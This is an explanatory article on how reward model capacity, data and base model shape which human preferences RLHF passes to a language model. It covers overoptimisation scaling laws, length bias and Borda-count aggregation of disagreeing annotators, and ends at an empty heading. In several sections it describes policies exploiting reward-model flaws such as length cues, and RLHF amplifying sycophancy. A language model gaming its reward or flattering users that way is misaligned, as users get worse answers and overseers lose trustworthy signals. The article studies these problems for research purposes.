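# How reward model capacity shapes which human preferences change a language model's behaviour

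## How a human preference reaches the policy, and what reward model capacity means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any response a single numerical score. The language model is then trained to produce responses with higher scores. In this setting the language model is called the "policy", meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and the version before this training is the base policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF is used for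 qualities that can't be checked in this way, including style, tone and much of what makes an answer useful.

In this process, the policy learns about the preferences of the people who compared responses only through the reward model's scores. Responses differ in many ways and people disagree about them, but the reward model is a finite network with one output. Its capacity, meaning what it can represent, therefore partly determines which preferences change the policy's behaviour.

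### From one comparison to a score

Suppose the prompt is "How many moons does Mars have?" One response names Phobos and Deimos in a single line. The other gives the same answer and adds a paragraph about their discovery. A labeller prefers the second. The training data contain the prompt, the two responses and the choice, but not the reason for it, which might have been the history, the friendlier tone or simply the length.

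*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, made this procedure standard. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors who labelled the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that labels may now also come from a prompted language model.

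To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the probability of a preference depend only on the gap between two scores. Write y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the other:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(gap), over all the comparisons. For the Mars pair, the loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.31 if the longer response leads by 1, and 1.31 if it trails by 1. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the gaps, so the loss stays the same.

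The score itself comes from two parts. A pretrained language model, the backbone, reads the prompt x and the response y and represents them as a vector φ(x,y), the embedding, which developers commonly take from the last token. A final layer, the reward head, turns this vector into a number:

r(x,y) = w·φ(x,y) + b.

*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the usual way to build a reward model, which is to start with a language model that has had supervised training and replace the layer that predicts the next token with a projection to a single number. The projection has weights w and a constant b. Of these, only w affects how two scores compare, because b cancels.

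One step of training shows how a label becomes a weight. The loss pushes w in the direction

(1 − σ(gap)) · (φ(x,y⁺) − φ(x,y⁻)).

The first factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal, approaches 1 when the model scores the rejected response far above the preferred one, and is about 0.05 when the preferred response already scores 3 higher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that pairs the model already orders with confidence therefore contribute almost nothing further. The second factor is the difference between the two embeddings. The update changes the weight on every property on which they differ, so the Mars comparison raises the weights on historical detail, tone and length together.

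Only other comparisons, in which these properties vary separately, can show which of them people cared about. If such comparisons are rare, the reward model may not learn to distinguish the properties. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) starts from reward models that exploit surface cues that do predict the chosen response in the training data. A model that relies on such a cue fits its data well, but its scores become unreliable when the policy later produces responses in which the cue no longer matches the quality.

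### Why one number can depend on many features

A reward model can represent more than one preference even though it has only one output. Its head computes w·φ, a sum with one term for each coordinate of the embedding, often thousands of them, so accuracy, politeness and length can all contribute to the score.

Some researchers have made these terms visible with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *IR³* (2026) applies one, and because the head is linear, the score splits into one contribution per active feature, which a person can inspect. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the reward model directly on such features, so changing the weight of one feature changes the rewards in a targeted way.

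A single score fixes how much each feature of a response counts relative to the others. If an accurate answer adds 2 points and a warm tone adds 0.5, those weights apply to every annotator, including those who find warmth irritating. The policy receives only the total of 2.5, with no record of which features contributed to it.

### Four meanings of capacity

In the simplest sense, a reward model's capacity is its number of parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives a range of 350 million to 70 billion and reports that larger reward models generally generalise better. Developers often choose the size for practical reasons. OpenAI used reward models of 6 billion parameters for InstructGPT, even though its largest policy had 175 billion, because the smaller ones saved computing power and training at the larger size could be unstable. It is hard to tell from parameter count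 alone which preferences a model can hold.

The embedding sets a more specific limit. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) treat the score as a function of the embedding φ(x,y) only. Two responses with the same embedding must therefore get the same score, no matter which head is used or how many labels mark one as better. If the embedding recorded only the length of the Mars answers, a correct paragraph and an incorrect one of equal length would tie. More often, two embeddings differ slightly, and the head needs a very large weight on that difference to give the responses clearly different scores.

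Capacity can also mean rank, the number of independent directions in embedding space from which a set of reward functions is built. A single linear head has one direction, w, so moving a response's embedding at right angles to w leaves its score unchanged. *LoRe* (2025) instead learns several basis rewards that all users share and gives each user their own weights for combining them. In the notation of *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), the K shared directions are the columns of a matrix V, user u has a weight vector w_u, and that user prefers y⁺ to the other response with probability σ(Δ·V w_u), where Δ is the difference between the two responses' embeddings. If the embedding has 4,096 coordinates and K is 8, a new user needs 8 weights instead of 4,096. Rank limits the number of independent reward functions but not the number of features each one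 uses, since a single direction can draw on all 4,096 coordinates.

The last sense of capacity is the number of reward models whose scores developers average. Lambert lists such ensembles among the remedies for overoptimisation, in which scores keep rising while real quality falls. Averaging reduces errors that differ between models, but it cannot remove an error that all of them make on the same response. It also does not always add capacity in the other senses. Averaging ten linear heads on the same embedding gives another linear head, whose weight vector is the mean of the ten, so the embedding distinguishes no more than before and the rank is still one. If the ten models have separate backbones, the average can respond to a property that only one of them detects, though at a tenth of that model's strength.

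These quantities can vary independently. A 70-billion-parameter backbone may map two responses to the same embedding when a much smaller one distinguishes them, and a developer can raise the rank without changing the embedding.

### From a score to a policy

Once the reward model exists, the policy generates responses, receives scores and shifts probability towards responses that score well. Left unchecked, it can drift into text that scores highly and reads badly. The training objective therefore includes a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the base policy: the average of log(π/π_base) over responses drawn from the new policy π. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used this penalty as of 2026. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective for a prompt x as

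maximise E_π[r(x,y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

The number β is the optimisation strength, and a larger β pushes the policy harder towards high scores. (Lambert and the InstructGPT paper use the same letter for the coefficient of the penalty, which is the inverse.)

If the policy could be any distribution at all, this problem would have an exact solution. Define

π_β(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(β r(x,y)) / Z, with Z = E_base[exp(β r(x,y))].

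Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing the objective in terms of π_β gives (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_β). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_β, so π_β maximises the objective.

The ideal policy is the base policy with its probabilities reweighted by score. If one response scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by e^β. A response the base policy never produces stays at probability zero, however high its score.

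It follows that optimisation affects every behaviour that goes along with the score, including behaviours that the reward model has no representation of. Let g(x,y) be any measurable property of a response, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Its average under the ideal policy is E_base[g · exp(βr)] / Z. Subtract its average under the base policy, E_base[g], and the difference is a covariance:

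E_β[g] − E_base[g] = Cov_base(g, exp(βr)) / Z.

Shapira and colleagues prove that a behaviour, measured by any bounded function g, becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur together with high values of exp(βr) among the base policy's responses. When β is small, the change is approximately β · Cov_base(g, r), so the behaviour becomes more common if responses that show it score higher on average than those that don't.

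Under stronger optimisation, a behaviour's average score is a poor guide to whether it becomes more common, because the exponential gives most of its weight to the highest scores. Suppose half of the base responses flatter the user. Of these, 99% score 0 and 1% score 10, while every response without flattery scores 1. Flattery has the lower average score, 0.1 against 1, and at β = 0.1 its share falls from 50% to 48%. At β = 1, however, its share rises to 99%. Rare mistakes that produce very high scores can therefore affect the policy more than the reward model's accuracy on typical responses.

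### A reward for length alone

Suppose a reward model has learned only to give 1 to long responses and 0 to short ones. Half of the base policy's responses are long, half are correct, and β = 1.

Then Z = 0.5 · e + 0.5 · 1 = 1.86, and the share of long responses rises from 0.50 to 0.5 · e / 1.86 = 0.73. The change in correctness depends on how correctness correlates with length in the base policy.

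| Correct among long responses | Correct among short responses | Correct overall, before | Correct overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The reward model, its scores and the strength of optimisation are the same in all three rows. In the middle row, accuracy rises only because the policy writes more long responses, though it looks as though the policy has learned to be accurate. A long response is no more likely to be correct than it was before. If the prompts or the base policy changed so that long responses were no longer more accurate than short ones, the accuracy gain would disappear.

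Pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher, would not reveal this. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect response from the population in the middle row, the correct response is longer in 64% of pairs, shorter in 4% and the same length in the rest. If labellers always choose the correct response, a reward model that measures only length matches their choices 80% of the time, counting each tie as half. Predicting labels well therefore does not guarantee that a reward model selects good responses or that a policy trained on it behaves well.

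The size of the shift also depends on how common the behaviour is under the base policy. If only 1% of base responses were long, the same reward and the same β would raise that share to 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues show that for any yes-or-no behaviour the shift contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's share under the base policy. A preference that clearly affects the reward scores can therefore barely change the policy if the base policy's responses vary little in that behaviour.

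### What real training does

Real training only approximates the reweighted optimum. Developers have often used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that samples responses from the current policy and makes many small, bounded updates. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, derive the direction of such updates from the penalised objective. In the notation used above, each sampled response pulls on the policy with strength

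r(x,y) − (1/β) · log(π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)).

The update makes responses with above-average values more likely at the expense of the others. As a favoured response becomes more likely, the second term grows and the update favours it less. At the ideal optimum, the expression equals (1/β) log Z for every response, so the average update is zero.

Actual runs may stop well before that. They also train the policy only on the responses they sample, and because one set of parameters serves all prompts, a change made for one prompt affects others. Shapira and colleagues therefore treat the formula as what PPO approximates when it runs near convergence with a sufficiently expressive network. The covariance identity is best used to predict which way a behaviour will move, but how far it moves depends on the run.

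Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model without any of this training. The base policy writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters stay as they were, and N takes the place of β as the measure of how hard the selection presses. Shapira and colleagues give a matching identity, in which the change in g is

N · Cov_base(g, U^(N−1)),

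where U is the share of base responses that score no higher than the one in question. Best-of-N therefore responds to the order of the scores and ignores their size, so stretching the gap between first and second place alters nothing. The identity needs scores without ties, a condition that the length example violates, but there the answer is easy to find directly. The selected response is short only if all N are short. With N = 4 the long share is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94, and in the population where 80% of long and 20% of short responses are correct, the correct share reaches 0.76.

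It can never pass 0.80, because once nearly every selected response is long, the reward model cannot distinguish among them, and more samples do not help. The same ceiling applies to the ideal policy as β grows. The ceiling is due to limited capacity, in the embedding sense, if φ contains no information about correctness, and to the labels or the training if φ contains that information but w gives it no weight.

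### Four outcomes for a preference

A reward model has *learned* a preference if it scores the preferred response higher when two responses differ only in the relevant feature. By this definition, the length-only model has not learned to prefer correctness, even though it agrees 80% of the time with labellers who care only about correctness.

A preference is *averaged away* if conflicting labels cancel. Suppose half of the annotators choose the longer response 73% of the time and the other half choose the shorter one 73% of the time. Overall, the longer response is chosen 50% of the time, so a score gap of zero minimises the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model therefore scores the longer and shorter responses equally, even though every annotator has a clear preference about length.

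A preference is *missed* if the embedding cannot express it. The score is flat in this case too, so you cannot tell from the score whether a preference was missed or averaged away. A richer embedding can recover a missed preference, but recovering one that was averaged away requires some way to tell annotators apart, such as separate weights for each user.

A preference is *amplified* if the policy shows it more than the labels or the base policy did, and it can be amplified relative to one but not the other. A score gap of 1 corresponds to labellers who choose the long response 73% of the time. If the base policy writes long responses half the time, the trained policy writes them 73% of the time at β = 1, which is more than the base policy and the same as the labels. At β = 2 the share is 88%, which is more than both. Shapira and colleagues measured changes of this kind for sycophancy, the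 tendency to endorse a user's false belief.

"Learned", "averaged away" and "missed" describe the reward model, while "amplified" describes the policy, so two of these terms can apply to the same preference. In the middle row of the table, for example, the reward model missed correctness, but the policy shows more of it than the base policy did.

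## Changing the size, the data and the base model of a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the point at which overoptimisation begins and how that point shifts as the reward model gets larger. Overoptimisation means that quality falls while the reward model's score still rises.

OpenAI had already observed the problem with real labellers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, optimised them to varying degrees against one reward model, and asked labellers to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until higher reward model scores went with summaries that labellers liked less. The researchers also trained seven reward models of 160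 million to 13 billion parameters and found that doubling the model size raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.8%, while doubling the data raised it by about 1.1%. These figures measure how well the reward models predicted labels, but they don't show how heavily a policy could be optimised against each one before its summaries got worse.

Measuring this with people would require a large batch of new comparisons for every reward model at every level of optimisation. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model in place of human labellers. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, called it the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the ground truth. They labelled the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They held out 10,000 of 100,000 such comparisons and used the remaining 90,000 to train "proxy" reward models ranging from 3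 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy, always of 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

The design is limited because the gold model is itself an imperfect reward model. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate long answers, a policy that becomes wordier counts as an improvement. The labels also never conflict, because one score orders every pair, so the experiment contains no disagreement that a proxy could average away. It measures how well a small network copies the preferences of a larger one, and how accurate the copy remains when a policy is optimized against it.

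### What a larger reward model changes

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the base policy. For best-of-N sampling they computed the divergence from N alone, as log N − (N−1)/N, which gives 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. With the base policy's average gold reward set to zero, two simple curves fitted the results:

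best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Each method has its own values of a, which describes the gain from early optimisation, and b, which describes how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The other curve can't be right very close to the base policy, because its slope there is infinite.

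In reinforcement learning, a single value of the coefficient a worked for reward models of every size, and only the coefficient b fell as the models grew. In best-of-N sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly with model size, and b again fell.

For a fixed a, a smaller b moves the peak of the gold reward to a larger d. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b, where the gold reward is a²/4b. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b·e^(a/b − 1). For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.5, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 with a gold reward of 1.36. If b is 0.4 instead, it peaks at a divergence of 20 with a reward of 1.79. At d = 1, however, log d is zero, so these two reinforcement learning curves give the same reward. Two reward models can therefore look equally good after light optimisation and differ a great deal after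 heavy optimisation.

The coefficient b may depend on size because larger reward models rely less on rules that hold only in the training data. Gao and colleagues first consider a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent noise. Picking responses with high proxy scores then partly means selecting for noise. If the gold reward and the noise follow normal distributions, each extra point of proxy score brings only Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points of gold reward, or half a point if the variances are equal. This slows the gain but never makes the gold reward fall. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, a proxy trained on data where longer answers are always better keeps rewarding length past the point where length helps. This explanation for b is plausible, but the experiment recorded total scores and did not identify which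 features the small and large proxies used.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training on new comparisons helped much more than repeating the same ones. The validation loss, which is 0.693 for a model that guesses, was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons. Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons than smaller ones to pass the threshold, but Gao and colleagues add that this contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings, so it may be specific to this set-up.

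*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar results on data with another gold model. Its experimental design came from research on ensembles as a remedy for overoptimisation. The fall in gold reward under best-of-N was more apparent when the proxy had less training data, and more pronounced when the labels were noisy. Some proxies were so poor that selecting by their scores lowered the gold reward from the start.

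Changing the size of the policy had much less effect on where the gold reward peaked. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion one because it started from a better position, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests that the point at which overoptimisation begins depends mostly on the reward model, though two policy sizes are thin evidence.

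### Small models and the appeal of length

Some methods train a policy on comparisons without building a separate reward model. They start from the formula for the ideal policy π_β and solve it for the reward:

r(x,y) = (1/β)·log(π_β(y|x) / π_base(y|x)) + (1/β)·log Z.

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in any comparison between two of them. Developers can then put the remaining log-ratio into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known method of this kind, and it uses the log-ratio as an implicit reward.

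In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods on Pythia, a family of open language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The task was again summarising Reddit posts. They tried seven strengths of the KL penalty and judged quality by whether GPT-4 preferred each summary to the one in the dataset. GPT-4 is therefore the gold model here, with whatever biases it has. Quality rose and then fell for all three methods. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it.

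They then measured how well length predicted the implicit reward. For each DPO model, they sampled summaries, fitted a straight line from length to the log-ratio, and recorded R², the share of variation in the log-ratio that the line explains. R² was higher for smaller models, most clearly the 1-billion-parameter one, and for models trained with a smaller KL budget, which must stay closer to the base policy. Rafailov and colleagues hypothesised that a model with limited capacity, either because it is small or because it must stay close to the base policy, extrapolates more strongly from simple features such as length.

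The result fits the idea that a limited network learns the easiest useful cue first, but it doesn't isolate the capacity of a reward model, because one network is both the policy and the implicit reward. A smaller network both writes and judges summaries differently, and the regression used each model's own summaries. A tight KL budget limits how far a policy moves rather than what a reward model can represent. R² is also an awkward measure here, because a large model could reward each extra word as much as a small one does and still have a lower R² if its rewards also respond to other things.

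Experiments with separate reward models remove the first of these difficulties. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the StackExchange forums, where users' votes marked the better answer. Early in training, the models ordered 82% of pairs correctly when users had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. Further training raised the second figure without lowering the first. The link between a model's choices and length weakened with both size and data, although it stayed stronger than the link in the votes themselves. When the reward models picked the best of 256 responses to a prompt, the 72-billion one also chose shorter responses than the 7-billion one. The association between small size and reliance on length therefore survives when the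 reward model and the policy are different networks. (Researchers have other ways of measuring and removing a preference for length, which do not depend on making the network bigger.)

*WorldPM* also compared different kinds of preference and found that size helped with some more than others. At every size, more data made the models better at spotting answers that contained planted errors or missed the question. For preferences between correct and incorrect answers in mathematics, coding and other subjects, the result depended on size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed to generalise on any of the six tests, the 7-billion model improved on two and got worse on some harder ones, and the 72-billion model improved on all six. These tests used known answers, so their results don't depend on a gold model's scores.

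On tests of subjective preference, more data did not steadily improve scores at any model size, and the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter models scored about the same. Wang and colleagues suspect that as their reward models came to favour length and formatting less, they agreed less with annotators who liked both. After a statistical correction for style, the 72-billion model beat the 7-billion one on the human annotations but was still slightly behind on GPT-4's. The forum voters and the test annotators were also different people. A larger reward model can therefore learn the preferences in its training data better without matching other people's any better.

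### The 2026 revision of the scaling laws

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, starting from a very simple model in which each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws beats the average by roughly σ·√(2 log m), so each additional draw adds less.

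M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. In this simple model they reveal nothing about any other response, so the best a policy can do is find the best of those 2M. Only a share s of responses are sensible answers to a given prompt, which leaves about 2sM. The permitted KL divergence K imposes a separate limit of σ·√(2K). Together these give

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2sM)}).

The smaller of the two quantities sets the ceiling. A developer with more comparisons can let the policy move further, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If s = 1 and K is not the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by 38%. The bound holds for any method of turning the comparisons into a reward model, so it contains no term for the reward model's size.

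Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and proxies built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, used each proxy to select among them by best-of-N with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward it reached at any N. For the 0.6-billion proxy with noiseless labels, a linear fit of these peaks against √(log M) had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M.

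This rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it does not separate √(log M) from log M. The p-value for the difference between those two was 1.000 after correction for multiple tests, because √(log M) is almost a linear function of log M over the range tested. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M rises from 6.4 to 12.6 and its square root from 2.53 to 3.55. Even if one form were exactly true, the other would explain about 99.8% of the variation at ten points spaced as in the study. More data would make the two easier to distinguish. Raising M from 300,000 to 30 million should add 59% of the gain made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons if the square root is right, and 74% if the plain logarithm is.

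Larger proxies gave somewhat better evidence for the square-root form. With noiseless labels, its R² was 0.989 at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.972 at 4 billion, and it fitted better than the plain logarithm at the 5% significance level in both cases. With noisy labels, about a third of which contradicted the gold ordering, the two forms were again close. The plain logarithm fitted slightly better at 0.6 billion parameters (0.954 against 0.951), and the square root did at 1.7 billion (0.963 against 0.957). The results barely changed when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-N with the ideal policy, which they approximated by reweighting the sampled responses by exp(βr). Growth is therefore slow and roughly logarithmic across these sizes, but the exact formula remains open.

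As M increases, the numbers of comparisons, prompts and training updates all increase together. Every prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. Each update used 600 comparisons and each reward model saw its data once, so the network was updated once for the first point on the curve and 500 times for the last. The curve involves no human labels and no policy trained by reinforcement learning.

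### The same comparisons on different base models

In the experiments with gold models, the proxies for each curve all came from one family of language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on different families. They began with ten widely used public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma, and had them score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used a dictionary from psychology to group the words into "agency" words, which concern individual goals, such as *success* and *freedom*, and "communion" words, which concern relationships, such as *love* and *friends*.

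Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than those built on Gemma did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The difference was medium-sized (a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43) and held across 54 wordings of the question.

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion, and trained both on the same comparisons with the same set-up. One dataset had about 77,000 pairs. They also drew samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset.

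With the 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then held steady. The amount of data mattered more than its source, and it took about 100,000 pairs or more to offset the gap. A reward model built on Qwen leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's, and it still differed from the other two at the largest data size. Two public reward models, again one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. However, their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values.

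Christian and colleagues found that the lean exists before any preference training, in the probabilities that the pretrained Llama and Gemma models assign to the same words. They also compared the instruction-tuned versions of both families, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 pairings, Llama leaned towards *freedom* and Gemma towards *love*, and the gap almost always grew with model size.

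A likely explanation is that the Bradley–Terry loss changes the scores only as far as the labelled pairs require, and people labelling answers about code or travel plans rarely have to choose between love and freedom. For comparisons the labels don't cover, the scores depend on the embeddings the backbone learned in pretraining.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) also found that the base model has an influence, using a different kind of test. It had reward models rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked the output of their own base model, or of its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did.

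Christian and colleagues scored words and did not train policies, so the effect on behaviour is an inference. The formula for the ideal policy shows how the effect would arise. If the policy and the reward model share a base, the base's lean enters the formula twice, through π_base and through r. The KL penalty can only keep the policy close to a starting point that already has the lean. Single-word answers may also exaggerate a difference that matters less in a long response.

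A developer therefore can't infer which preferences a reward model has learned from its parameter count alone. Parameter count predicted a good deal in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the model family, the source of the labels and the number of comparisons stayed the same while size varied. Two reward models of similar size but from different families can learn from identical comparisons and still rank *love* and *freedom* differently. Using bigger versions of both might widen the difference. Size affects how complicated a preference the network can represent, as the tests on mathematics and code show. But pretraining determines which preferences it starts with, and the comparisons correct only the ones they cover.

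A gold model's values can also depend on its base model. Gao and colleagues built the gold model and all the proxies on GPT-3, so any values that the family shares would have raised both scores together and gone unnoticed. Aouad and colleagues paired a gold model built on Llama with proxies built on Qwen, two families whose values still differed in Christian's experiments after 106,000 comparisons. Some of the gap between those proxies and their gold model may therefore come from this difference in values, which a larger Qwen proxy would not necessarily remove.

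## One score for annotators who disagree

Unlike the labels in Gao and colleagues' experiments, people's labels often conflict. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Leaving aside pairs on which nobody felt strongly, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and linked more than 75% of the disagreements to things like how long or technical an answer should be, or what a vague prompt was asking for. Errors in the responses contributed to only 14% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 24% in the HelpSteer2 sample.

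The Bradley–Terry model treats all such disagreement as noise around one shared score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) instead attributes it to "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion they were applying, or the date. In the paper's example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who say whether they want to read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the reward model learns to give information about the grants a low score. The customer's income is hidden context here because the reward model's input contains only the question and the answer.

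### The voting rule inside the loss

When annotators disagree, fitting one score to their labels works like an election, and the Bradley–Terry loss determines the voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the rule is Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

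| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. It has the fewest first places (six), but only four voters put it last. Under two other well-known voting rules, A or B would win instead.

For a reward model, the candidates are the possible responses to a prompt. The Borda count of a response y is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random rival response z. The link to the Bradley–Terry loss takes only a few steps, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out. Suppose that comparisons are unlimited and that the score of each response can take any value. At the minimum of the loss, a small change to r(y) makes no difference, which requires

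Borda(y) = average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side is the win rate that the scores predict for y, and it rises whenever r(y) rises. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who all assumed that one set of scores had generated the choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the scores also rank responses by Borda count when the choices depend on hidden context.

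### Sixty per cent against forty

Suppose there are only two responses, A and B. Sixty per cent of annotators prefer A by 1 unit of utility and forty per cent prefer B by 10. The labels carry no noise, so everyone always picks the response they prefer. If g is the score of A minus the score of B, the average loss is

−0.6 · log σ(g) − 0.4 · log σ(−g).

The loss is smallest when σ(g) = 0.6, which gives g = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of A. But mean utility favours B by 0.4 · 10 − 0.6 · 1 = 3.4. The fitted gap would still be 0.41 if the minority preferred B by 1,000 units, because a label records only which response someone chose, not how strongly they preferred it. An ideal policy that starts with A and B equally likely produces A 60% of the time at β = 1 and 88% of the time at β = 5.

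Developers often take a majority vote among the annotators of each pair before training. If most annotators prefer response A to response B, every label then favours A. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grows, so only regularisation or the end of training limits the gap.

No other way of fitting the comparisons would reliably recover mean utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations choosing between responses A and B. In the first, half the people prefer B by 3 and half prefer A by 1, so B is better on average. In the second, half prefer B by 1 and half prefer A by 3, so A is better on average. Both populations choose each response half the time, so any method that uses only their choices must give the same answer for both. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends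 the result to noisy annotators, whose chance of choosing a response varies smoothly with how much they prefer it.

With more than two responses, the ranking also depends on which responses are compared. In another of Siththaranjan's examples, 60% of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the others, and C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest mean utility, 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and beats each of them by 60 to 40. But B beats C by 90 to 10, so B wins 65% of its comparisons on average, while A wins 60%. B therefore gets the highest score, though A would come first if C were not in the data.

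Shirali and colleagues looked for this sensitivity in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. They treated the answer options as rival responses and estimated utilities for different groups of respondents. Changing how often each option appeared as a rival could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top option in 136. A developer may therefore change which response ranks first by changing which responses are compared, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

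### When averaging does match mean utility

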